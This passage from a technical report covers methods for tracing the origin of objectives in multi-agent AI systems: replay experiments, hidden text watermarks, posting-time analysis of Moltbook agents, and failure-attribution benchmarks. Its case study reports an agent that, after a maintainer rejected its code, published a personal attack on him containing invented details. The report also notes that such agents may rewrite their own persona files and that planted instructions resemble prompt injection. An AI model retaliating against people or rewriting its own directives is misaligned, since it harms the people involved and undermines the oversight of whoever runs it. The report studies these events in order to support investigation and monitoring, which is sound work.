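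The number of combinations to test grows quickly, reaching 32 with five texts. A smaller test runs the system with all five texts, with none, with each text removed in turn, and with each text alone, for a total of 12 conditions. The runs with a single text show whether any of them is enough by itself.

Agents can also replace a missing source on their own. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) emphasises that an agent's contribution depends on the workflow around it. If the engineers removed A entirely, the orchestrator might search the web itself and find the same advice column. The 15 per cent would still appear in C's brief, so A would seem to have had no part in it.

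### What other replay methods change

Most other replay methods replace a bad step with a better one and check whether the run then succeeds. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model for three slightly corrected versions of each step. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any version leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The paper's experiments ran the later steps for only one of the four test sets, on Python programming. For the others, on arithmetic, web questions and medical research, a model predicted the result. When the agent is unpredictable, luck can easily inflate a score based on the best of three attempts.

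*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an analysing model the failed run and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, the model proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system reruns from that step, stopping once a correction produces a success. The earliest step whose correction does this is the "decisive error". *AgenTracer* also corrupts a step in a successful run and checks whether the run then fails. This second procedure would suit the supply case better, since it needs no correct answer. Engineers could take a renewal that produced a polite brief, add the memory note and see whether a threat appears.

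In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the edits closest to the supply case, changing an orchestrator's plan or its instructions to subagents. They found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful repair is poor evidence of where the failure originated. For example, rewriting C's brief politely would stop the threat whether it came from the note, the page or the model.

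In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) replace false claims made by scientific agents with corrections checked against outside sources. They freeze the earlier context and memory, then try different sets of corrections until the final answer becomes right or they run out of attempts. This corrected the final answer in 65 of 141 failures. A successful set may include corrections that made no difference.

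| Method | What it needs | Could it test the memory note? |
|---|---|---|
| CAR, by Shah | A way to score the outcome, and tools that give repeatable results | Yes, by editing the context |
| CausalFlow, by Bonagiri and colleagues | A check for success and a structured log | Only indirectly, by rewriting the step that loaded it |
| AgenTracer, by Zhang and colleagues | The correct answer and a system that can run on from any step | Yes, if engineers add the note to a polite run |
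| DoVer, by Ma and colleagues | Saved checkpoints and a measure of progress | No, because it edits plans and briefs |
| The method of Feng and colleagues | The correct answer and evidence against each false claim | No, unless the note is false |

*AgentSentry* (2026) applies a similar idea while an agent is still working. When a tool returns new content, the method reruns the agent's next decision under controlled conditions, holding the rest of the state fixed. It does this to tell whether the action serves the user's request or follows something in the content. This is very close to tracing where a brief came from, though the method's purpose is to block attacks.

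### Models and systems that do not repeat themselves

Even a rerun with no changes often goes differently. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, but complete reruns reproduced the original failure only 67.97 per cent of the time. All three out of three reruns reproduced it in only 41.42 per cent of cases.

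Their system, SymTrace, improves on this by replaying the recorded beginning of a run. It restarts the agents and intercepts every model and tool call. If a call matches the recorded request, SymTrace returns the recorded result; otherwise, the replay stops. From the chosen step on, calls go to the live models and tools. This reproduced the failure 80.78 per cent of the time, and did so in all three runs 52.43 per cent of the time. Because results still vary, there is good reason to count outcomes over many runs.

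Answers are harder to reproduce exactly when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. On equipment they controlled, all 34 calls gave identical answers. Four comparisons is a tiny sample, but Shah also warns that hosted models vary at temperature zero, partly because the provider processes different customers' requests together. The supply case needs the restored system to produce threats at the same rate as the original would have, but it doesn't need identical answers.

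A restored system can also appear identical to the original and then behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. The restored snapshots had the same hashes as the originals. But 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original continuation when the tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and 20 differed when they failed 20 per cent of the time. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had left out the system's place in its sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result, but the experiment shows why engineers should compare a restored run with the original and not just with another restored run.

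### Tools with real effects

If all 80 reruns went as far as C's email, the supplier could receive 42 more threats. Shah avoids this problem by using simulated tools and does not cover real ones. Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents can issue refunds and send emails harmlessly. Their software checks that each replayed result matches the record exactly before it changes anything.

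Stopping at C's brief prevents the emails but doesn't solve the problem for earlier steps. A's web search could return different pages today, so the engineers should use the stored results. But once they remove the advice column, A may run a new search that has no stored result. They then have to use either a live search or a simulated one, and do the same in every condition. They should also stop the scaffold from saving new memory notes, or one rerun could influence the next.

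Some runs can't be restored. Shen and colleagues could faithfully reconstruct only 70 of the 94 coding runs they tried, even in isolated environments. The other 24 produced values that changed every time.

### Models that have changed since the run

A company may start its investigation after the model behind the orchestrator has been updated or retired. Rerunning the case on the new version shows how that version responds to the note, which may be quite different from how the original responded.

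Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, studied a related problem with small open models. They used reruns to choose which action to change in a failed run, then measured how much that change helped the original model. In a simulated household, choosing with the original model's own reruns raised its chance of success by 0.71 more than choosing at random. Using versions of the same model after one round of extra training for the reruns lost 0.55 to 0.60 of that benefit, using a larger model lost 0.25, and using the original model at temperature zero lost 0.13.

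These experiments were about choosing repairs, not finding sources, but the same thing could easily happen with the memory note if the new version had learned to ignore old notes or avoid threats. The company should record the exact model version and settings, and keep access to that version for as long as it can. If that version becomes unavailable, results from its successor are only indirect evidence about the original run.

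### The cost of enough reruns

Testing every step of a 60-step run 20 times takes 1,200 reruns, many of which repeat most of the task. Shen and colleagues used 15,576 continuations to study 47 failed runs, or about 331 per run. They kept the number down by sampling eight continuations at widely spaced points and then looking more closely where the chance of success fell sharply.

Testing sources can take much less computation, because the backward search has already narrowed the list and each rerun can stop at the brief. Engineers can first remove all the suspected sources together. If the threat appears about as often as before, they should look elsewhere before testing combinations. If it mostly disappears, they can restore the sources one at a time.

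Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. In the supply case, the company could reasonably stop after 80 runs. It already has good reason to correct the memory note, and finding out whether the web page really adds ten points to the risk of a threat would take about 360 more.

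## Inferring the source when records are missing

The supplier who received C's threat has only the email, and perhaps the times when earlier emails arrived. The supplier can't read the orchestrator's context or rerun the orchestrator. A company that never kept logs is in much the same position, as is anyone harmed by an agent running on a stranger's computer. Without recorded links, an investigator has to infer the source from what the agents wrote, when they acted and what the people behind them are willing to say.

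### Marks hidden in the text

A company can prepare for lost logs by having each agent leave a statistical mark in everything it writes. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. They designed it for text that somebody has copied from an agent system into a report or an email without the logs.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. IET adjusts the scores slightly:

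1. It uses the agent's identity and the previous token to compute a shuffled order for the vocabulary.
2. It arranges the scores in that order.
3. It raises the scores at some positions and lowers them at others, following a pattern tied to that agent.
4. It puts the scores back in their normal order, and the model chooses a token.

Because the shuffle depends on the previous token, the mark doesn't keep favouring the same words, which should make it hard for a reader to notice.

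Anyone with the agents' secret keys can recompute the shuffles and check whether the tokens tend to fall where A's pattern raised the scores. A single token reveals very little, so IET averages over 64 at a time:

f(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + … + x(t+63, a)] / 64

Here x(t, a) is the value of agent a's pattern at token t. IET moves this window along the text 16 tokens at a time and measures the margin between the best-scoring agent and the runner-up. Where one agent's text ends and another's begins, the window contains words from both, so the margin should narrow. IET keeps a running total of the margin's deviations from its average. It places a boundary where that total is furthest from zero, provided it passes a threshold, and then labels each segment with the agent that scores best there.

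Nian and colleagues tested IET on groups of four to six agents that all used the same small model. It assigned 94 to 96 per cent of tokens to the right agent. A classifier based on word choice was right for 80 to 84 per cent. ChatGPT, which had to divide up the text just by reading it, was right for 19 to 32 per cent, not much better than guessing.

The mark survived some kinds of editing. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made almost no difference, except for small drops in some of the six-agent groups. The researchers also removed the agents' names from records of failed runs and asked a model to identify the agent responsible for each failure. When the model read the whole record at once, removing the names cut its accuracy from 54 to 5 per cent without the marks, and from 51 to 26 per cent with them. But when the researchers re-cut the messages at random points and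 the model went through them step by step, the marks lowered its accuracy from 36 to 27 per cent.

None of these tests involved paraphrasing, which an orchestrator does when it turns a report into a brief. If the orchestrator put A's advice into its own words, those words would carry the orchestrator's mark. Even an exact quotation of A's line about 15 per cent would fill only a dozen or so of the 64 tokens in a window, probably too few to stand out.

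In the supply case, C's email would carry C's mark, and C's brief would carry the orchestrator's. The advice column would carry no mark, because its author wasn't one of the company's agents. So the marks can identify who wrote a passage, but not who wanted the thing requested in it. IET also draws a graph of which agent's text follows which, but Nian and colleagues point out that this graph may not match which agents communicated with each other.

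The supplier couldn't check any of this without the company's keys. The company could also use those keys to generate new text with A's mark, so in a dispute the marks have the same weakness as logs signed with a key the company holds.

### Regular and irregular timing

Timing can be useful even if nobody prepared for an investigation, because many websites show when each post appeared. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used timing to study Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Some of its agents seemed to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete, and Li wanted to know whether the agents or their owners were behind such posts.

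Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes each agent on a regular cycle called a heartbeat. On Moltbook, an agent would wake every four hours or more, read some posts, decide whether to write one, and go dormant again. Its owner could also prompt it at any time. Li reasoned that regular posting suggests the heartbeat and irregular posting suggests the owner, and measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

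CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

Suppose an agent posts five times, at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean interval is 4 hours, the standard deviation is √[(0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4] = 0.71, and the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.71/4 = 0.18. A second agent posts at intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 14 and 1 hours. The mean interval is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.78, so the CoV is 1.44.

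Li calculated the CoV for every account with at least five posts over two weeks:

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Undecided | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These 9,838 accounts were only 18 per cent of the total. The other 46,094 had posted too rarely to classify.

The heartbeat controls when an agent wakes, not whether it posts. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time would therefore have a CoV of 0.71 and count as undecided, even if its owner never intervened. It would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

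### The shutdown as a check

A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The platform reset every agent's access token before it came back, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

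Li treats this as the main evidence that the method works. It suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners. But every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return doesn't show that the owner dictated the posts. It is also unclear how the 36.9 per cent fits with the 54.8 per cent in the main results. Li says here that human-influenced agents returned first, but writes elsewhere in the paper that heartbeat agents resumed before human operators did.

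The shutdown may also have distorted the measurements. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but mentions no adjustment for the outage. An agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown might have 20 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44. Its CoV would be 1.44, the same as the erratic agent's above, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

Li also scored each account's posts for signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, and classified the owners' Twitter accounts by features such as having no followers. Neither signal was significantly associated with timing (Cramér's V was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li concludes that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That's possible, but the same result would appear if irregular timing had little to do with human involvement.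 Deciding between these explanations would require posts whose true source is known, which Li acknowledges not having.

Timing seems more reliable for linking accounts to one another. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's earlier data. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment this close together, so a shared script is the best explanation. Here, mechanical timing is evidence of human control, the opposite of how Li interprets it in the main analysis.

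Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted public attention. Three of those accounts had irregular timing, one was undecided, and two had no usable classification. Comparing wording gave the most convincing origin. Agents often wrote about "my human", and Moltbook's instruction file had suggested that they share something they had helped their human with. Thousands of agents could therefore have got the same idea from that one file, without their owners prompting them.

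### Objectives in a persona file

An agent that posts exactly on schedule may still be following an objective that its owner wrote weeks ago. At the start of every session, each OpenClaw agent reads `SOUL.md`, a persona file that describes its character. If an owner adds "promote my cryptocurrency whenever you can" to it and never interacts with the agent again, the agent will post at perfectly regular times while pursuing an objective that came entirely from a human.

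A task brief covers one job, whereas a persona file applies to everything the agent does. A line in the persona file may have no visible effect for weeks, until a situation it covers arises. An investigator who reads only that day's messages would then miss the source.

The file can also have several authors. OpenClaw supplies a default version, the owner can change it, and the default text invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The agent might also add something it read on a website. Tracing a line therefore requires the same kind of history as tracing a memory note, plus a record of whether the owner or the agent made each edit. A case from February 2026 shows how important those records are.

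### An agent attacks a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change, and Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. The agent's blog then carried a 1,100-word attack accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the post drew on his past contributions and personal information from the web, and presented invented details as fact.

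At first nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh could see its posts, its code and its comments on GitHub, but not its persona file, its model or any messages from its owner. Shambaugh set out two explanations. Either a human had told the agent to attack, directly or through the persona file, or the agent had attacked unprompted after editing its own persona file.

After a reader showed him how to collect data on the agent's public activity, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. A person could hardly have kept this up, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch, and an owner could have sent the agent a single message during those eight hours without changing the public record.

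A chart of the agent's activity by time of day was less helpful. Much of what the agent did was reply to other people, so the chart probably showed when American users were awake. Anyone using such a chart to work out an owner's time zone could easily find the users' time zone instead.

The agent's own account was no better. In a comment, it said its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but only after the incident. It also seemed to say it had deployed itself. Shambaugh called the comment confused and gave it little weight.

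### What the operator disclosed

The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. According to Shambaugh, the operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule and blog often about its work. When the agent asked about comments from other people, the operator usually told it to respond on its own. The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. They said that afterwards they had told the agent only to "act more professional".

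The operator also published the persona file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It did not mention Shambaugh or include any instruction to attack anyone.

Comparing this file with OpenClaw's default helps to separate its possible authors:

| Line in the file | Evidence | Probable author |
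|---|---|---|
| The file is the agent's to evolve | The default has the same line | OpenClaw's developers |
| "Have strong opinions" | The default says "have opinions" | The developers, then the operator or the agent |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The spelling mistake looks human | The operator |
| "Don't stand down" | The operator doesn't know when it appeared | Unknown |

The last line matters most because it tells the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on, so the agent may have picked up the idea there and written it into the file. The operator may instead have written the line and forgotten, or may be lying.

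The attack combined several objectives that seem to have different origins. The operator supplied the aim of getting code into scientific projects and the instruction to blog about it. The phrase "Don't stand down" could have prompted the agent to treat a rejected change as a fight. Nothing the operator disclosed suggested attacking one maintainer's character, so that objective may have come from the model or from a message the operator hasn't revealed.

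### What stayed unknown

Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75 per cent. That figure covers both the possibility that the operator made the agent's persona file combative and the possibility that the agent changed the file itself. He put the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. These are one well-informed person's judgements, and he lists evidence on each side.

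The agent's posts use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement uses curly ones and contains spelling mistakes. This suggests that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and that something else produced the agent's posts. It is only weak evidence about who ordered the attack, because the agent would have used straight apostrophes whether or not it was told to write the attack.

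The persona file has a similar problem. The agent published its own copy, which matches the operator's except that the last few lines are missing. But the operator could upload to the agent's blog, so the two copies may not be independent. Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh asked whoever claimed the agent to send him a unique code and post it on one of the agent's accounts. Posting the code would prove that the person controlled the account, but not that their story was true.

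The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Even if those companies kept logs, an investigator would have to combine records from all of them. Shambaugh doesn't say in his account which model wrote the attack, which makes a rerun difficult. Researchers could give new agents the published persona file, with and without "Don't stand down", and reject their code, but this would show only whether the line can cause retaliation, not whether it caused this attack.

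The edit history of the persona file and the operator's messages during those first eight hours would have resolved most of the remaining questions. Shambaugh asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version.

### Wording the conclusion

An investigator who works from outputs should write down the observation, the inference and the part that remains open. It is easy to let the inference replace the observation:

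| Evidence | What a report can say | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A passage carries the orchestrator's mark | "The orchestrator probably generated this passage" | "The orchestrator originated the demand" |
| An account posts irregularly | "The posts do not fit a regular schedule" | "A human wrote the posts" |
| An account posts every four hours | "The timing is consistent with a scheduled agent" | "The agent chose its own objective" |
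| An account is active for 59 hours without a break | "Software was almost certainly running the account" | "Nobody told the agent to attack" |
| An anonymous operator denies ordering an attack | "The operator denies it, and no available log confirms or refutes this" | "The operator did not order it" |
| A persona file contains a combative line | "This line could have prompted the attack" | "This line caused the attack" |

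Careful findings can be overstated when other people repeat them. When considering whether a human had posed as MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh cited Li's study as estimating that 54 per cent of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". Li had found irregular posting intervals in 54.8 per cent of the accounts that had posted at least five times. Shambaugh added that it was unclear whether the figure meant humans prompting agents or something more manual, but still presented a measure of posting intervals as an estimate of impersonation.

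A general hedge doesn't tell readers which part of a claim is in doubt. For example, the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, used the title of its 2026 record of the case to say that the agent "allegedly" published the post. A more useful description would be: "The post appeared during a long stretch of automated activity. The agent's anonymous operator denies ordering it and has published a persona file that could have prompted it. No available record shows who wrote the relevant line, or what the operator told the agent before the post appeared."

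## Measuring how often the tracing is right

When a tracing system identifies the memory note as the source of C's threat, the company needs to know how often such answers are wrong. The best-known tests measure how well a system finds the step that made a group of agents fail, which is a related skill.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent at fault in each log and its "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Methods tested on the benchmark have to identify both the agent and the exact step from the log.

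In the first tests, the best method for identifying agents was right 53.5 per cent of the time, while the best method for identifying steps was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Picking a step at random would have been right about 11.6 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, which had more than 90 steps, step accuracy fell almost to zero.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 72.3 per cent for agents and 50.0 per cent for steps in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, the highest overall step score among the 2026 results here. Their filter, DuoTrace, picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes only those and their neighbours to an existing method, CORRECT. In the same comparison, AgenTracer, the 2025 system that learned from reruns, scored 63.6 and 32.1 per cent. These totals give more weight to short logs because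 there are more of them. If short and long logs were weighted equally, as in the 2025 figure, DuoTrace's step score would be about 45 per cent.

Two other papers did slightly better on the long logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how a mistake spreads before choosing a step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts recent models to find the error. Its percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 63 and 28, so it seems to have scored only half of the logs.

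| Method | Exact step, 126 short logs | Exact step, 58 long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o reading one step at a time (2025) | 20% | 8% |
| AgenTracer (2025) | 37% | 21% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace (2026) | 59% | 31% |
| The method of Liao and colleagues (2026) | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simply prompted (2026) | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simply prompted (2026) | 46% | 39% |
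| FAMAS (2025) | 24% | 41% |

FAMAS scores best on the long logs, but it has an advantage over the others because it reruns the task repeatedly and must be given the correct answer.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the error than their answers do. With the best prompt, one 7-billion-parameter model identified the exact step in 14 per cent of the short logs. A simple classifier trained on the same model's activations identified it in 48 per cent. Prompting alone may therefore understate how well a model could locate the error.

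### Finding every error

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test in one respect, because a method has to find both the span and the type of each error. It contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. In 2025 the best model got both right 18 per cent of the time on web research and 5 per cent on programming, or 11 per cent overall.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 62 and 64 per cent for a system built at Deepchecks that judges each span separately. The same underlying model, GPT-5.4, scored 15 and 1 per cent when it read the whole trace at once.

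Researchers use different measures, though. Madvil and colleagues give the share of *reported* errors that match a label. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of *labelled* errors that a method finds. A TRAIL trace has 5.7 errors on average, so a system that reported only one error per trace, always correctly, would score 100 per cent on the first measure and about 18 per cent on the second. The 62 per cent is a big improvement, but it doesn't measure how many errors the system missed.

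### High scores without reading the log

A method can also score well because of a pattern in the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. It was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data, because most of the failing agents had given up and the labels marked the point where they gave up. They could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

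*RecordRoute* (2026) reports results for a system that learned from labelled logs. On kinds of task it had not seen in training, the system found the exact step 82 per cent of the time. On agent frameworks it had not seen, its pooled score was 49.0 per cent, slightly below the 49.4 per cent it would have scored by always naming the last step. Companies should therefore test a tracing system on the scaffold they use, and compare its score with that of the simplest rule they can think of.

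Benchmark designers can choose test cases on which simplistic rules fail. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) mixes 885 failed runs with 538 correct ones, so a method must also recognise when a run contains no mistake.

### Why these scores are only indirect evidence

If Who&When included the supply case and counted the offended supplier as a failure, the correct answer would be the orchestrator, at the step where it wrote C's brief. A method could give that answer without helping the company work out whether the objective came from the developer's line, the web page, the memory note or the model. The developer's line couldn't be an answer, because it isn't a step that any agent took.

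The benchmark also includes only failed runs. If the supplier had given in to C's threat, the run would have counted as a success, but the manager might still want to know who decided to threaten people.

Wang and colleagues, whose survey supplied the nine relations, catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that evaluates a complete provenance chain. Such a chain runs from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its outside effects and any repair. The labels in these benchmarks cover one kind of link at a time, such as whether a source supports a claim.

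That finding applies only to their catalogue, not to the whole field. They built the catalogue by following citations from 15 works, and no second person independently checked how they classified each benchmark. The catalogue omits Who&When, so it could easily omit a full-chain test too.

Other recent benchmarks are larger but still concern errors rather than the origins of objectives. *CatchBench* (2026) describes one with 12,326 runs containing deliberately injected mistakes, and *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) provides 1,000 checked cases from research agents. NeuroTaint's 400 scenarios are closer to tracing provenance because each has a known source, but they test whether one suspected source affected an action, while an investigator usually has to choose between several.

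### Planting objectives with a known origin

A company can build the missing test for its own system. The idea is to plant objectives at known points and see whether the tracing system finds its way back to them:

1. Write harmless objectives that the agents would be unlikely to pursue unprompted, such as asking a supplier for its recycling policy.
2. Put each objective in one place: the user's message, the system prompt, a memory note or a document that a subagent will read.
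3. Run the system with its normal logging, then run it again without the planted text.
4. Check whether the objective reached a subagent's brief.
5. Give the logs to the tracing system without the list of plants. For each objective that arrived, it should name an origin, a path and a confidence level, or answer "unknown".
6. Compare its answers with the list.

The same objective should appear in different places in different runs. Otherwise the tracing system could learn that questions about recycling always come from documents.

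The clean run in step 3 is a control. If the orchestrator asks about recycling without the planted text, the engineers can't be sure the text was the source in the run that included it. Sanayei and colleagues used a similar design to test a system that checks agents' work, pairing 637 runs that contained an injected fault with clean versions. The system detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean runs.

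Step 4 is easy to forget, but without it, an agent that ignores the planted text makes the tracing system look worse. This probably happened when NeuroTaint switched to a stronger model. Runs in which the planted text had no effect are still useful for catching false attributions, where the tracing system names the planted document as the source of an unrelated line in the brief just because the document was present.

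This method can't plant an objective in the model itself unless the engineers train a model to have it. They can partly make up for this by including objectives that the orchestrator produces in clean runs, where "the planted text" is always the wrong answer.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose 200 planted objectives reach a subagent. The tracing system names the right origin for 170 and the wrong one for 10, and leaves 20 unknown.

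| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Right answers as a share of all the origins it named | 170/180 = 94% |
| Recall | Right answers as a share of all the planted objectives | 170/200 = 85% |
| Share left unknown | Objectives for which it named no origin | 20/200 = 10% |

With a sample this small, the 95 per cent interval is about 90 to 97 per cent for precision and 79 to 89 per cent for recall.

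The three numbers need to be read together, because a company that looked only at recall could mistake guessing for an improvement. If the engineers made the system guess on the 20 unknowns and it got 5 right, recall would rise to 87.5 per cent, but precision would fall to 87.5 per cent.

Overall recall can also be high when recall for one source is low. Suppose the engineers planted 50 objectives in each place, and the system correctly traced 50 from user messages, 48 from system prompts, 45 from documents and 27 from memory notes. The total is the same 170, but recall for memory notes is only 54 per cent, which is the relevant figure if old notes cause most of the company's trouble.

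*Path accuracy*, a stricter measure, is the share of planted objectives for which the system correctly identifies the origin and every link in the path. If 136 of the 170 answers with the correct origin also have a correct path, path accuracy is 136/200, or 68 per cent. The other 34 answers identify the right document but get at least one link wrong. For example, the system might report that B read the document when A did, in which case changing B's instructions would not fix the problem.

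*Calibration* is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gave 120 of its 180 answers with 99 per cent confidence and got 114 right. It gave the other 60 with 80 per cent confidence and got 56 right. Its average confidence is 93 per cent, close to its precision of 94 per cent. But the answers it was surest of were wrong 5 per cent of the time, instead of the 1 per cent its stated confidence implied, and those are the answers an investigator is least likely to check.

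### When unusual origins are rare

A planted test contains far more unusual origins than ordinary work does, and this makes alarms look more trustworthy than they are. Take a detector that flags any task in which a subagent's objective came from somewhere other than the user. It catches 95 per cent of such tasks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If 2 per cent of the company's tasks really have another origin, 10,000 tasks would look like this:

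| True origin | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhere other than the user | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| The user | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms (28 per cent) are correct. In a test where half the tasks had a planted origin, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The share is lower here because a much larger proportion of the tasks are ordinary, and the detector raises false alarms on some of them.

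Overall accuracy doesn't measure how well the detector finds problems. The detector classifies 95 per cent of the tasks correctly, but a rule that always outputs "the user" would classify 98 per cent correctly without finding any problems.

The detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent for 90 per cent of its alarms to be right. Even if the 97 per cent detection rate and 2 per cent false-alarm rate that Sanayei and colleagues achieved carried over to this task, only about half the alarms would be right. Naagarajan and Streif had the same problem with failure detection and recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

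A second check on the flagged tasks, such as rerunning them without the suspected text, would help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 181 of the true alarms and 25 of the false ones, so 88 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be right. If both checks compared wording, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, and the gain would be smaller.

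The detector's silence is more informative than its alarms. Only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged tasks had another origin, about one in a thousand.

### What planted tests miss

Engineers plant each test objective in one place, so it has a single origin, but a real objective can have more than one. In the first version of the supply case, the threat depended on the developer's line and took its wording from a web page. Engineers can imitate this by planting half an objective in each of two places, or the whole objective in both, and giving a trace full marks only if it names both places.

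Distinctive objectives are easy to trace. A planted question about recycling policy will probably reach the brief in nearly the same words, so a simple search would find it. An instruction to "bargain hard on price" is harder to trace because it can turn into a threat that shares no words with it. A fair test needs some planted instructions that only hint at the objective, and some that pass through several agents and a summary. The engineers should report those results separately, since the easy cases could otherwise raise the average and hide poor results on the harder ones.

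The agents may notice the test. An odd request in the middle of a web page looks like a prompt injection, so a careful model may ignore it, which leaves nothing to trace, or remark on where it came from, which reveals the answer. Planted requests that resemble the company's ordinary instructions reduce the problem, but they are also more likely to appear in the clean runs.

Engineers could avoid planting by having people label real cases, but people disagree. The three Who&When experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled those by discussion. They also based their labels on judgement about what a correction would have done, rather than on reruns.

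Labelling a whole path is harder still, because several graphs of the same run can be reasonable. One person might include a text that was present but unnecessary, and another might leave it out. Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to score a system fairly:

- Accept any graph that fits the log under agreed rules.
- Score each link separately, and give less weight to links that fewer annotators marked.
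- Compare the system's graph with the smallest one that explains the result under replay.

The last option would be a poor choice when two sources were each enough to produce the threat, because the smallest graph would include only one of them. Whichever option a company picks, Wang and colleagues want it to publish how often the annotators agreed, since that limits how high a score can meaningfully go. They also recommend separate scores for recorded and inferred links. Recorded links are easy to get right because they can be checked against the log, so a combined score would make the system look better than it is.

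### Accuracy for debugging, audit and blame

There is no agreed pass mark for any of these uses, but they clearly need different things.

**Debugging** can tolerate a lot of error. An engineer who gets a wrong answer loses some time and tries the next candidate, so a short list that usually contains the right source is good enough. Near misses can also help: *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) finds a step within five of the labelled one in 72.8 per cent of cases, which tells a person roughly where to look. Software that intervenes automatically can tolerate less error, because if it picks a step after the error, it may act too late to prevent it. When only answers at the labelled step or up to three steps before it count, the figure drops to 50.2 per cent.

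Patterns over many runs can be reliable even when single answers are not. In the 2025 Who&When tests on the long logs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, even though they got most individual steps wrong. That may be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve first.

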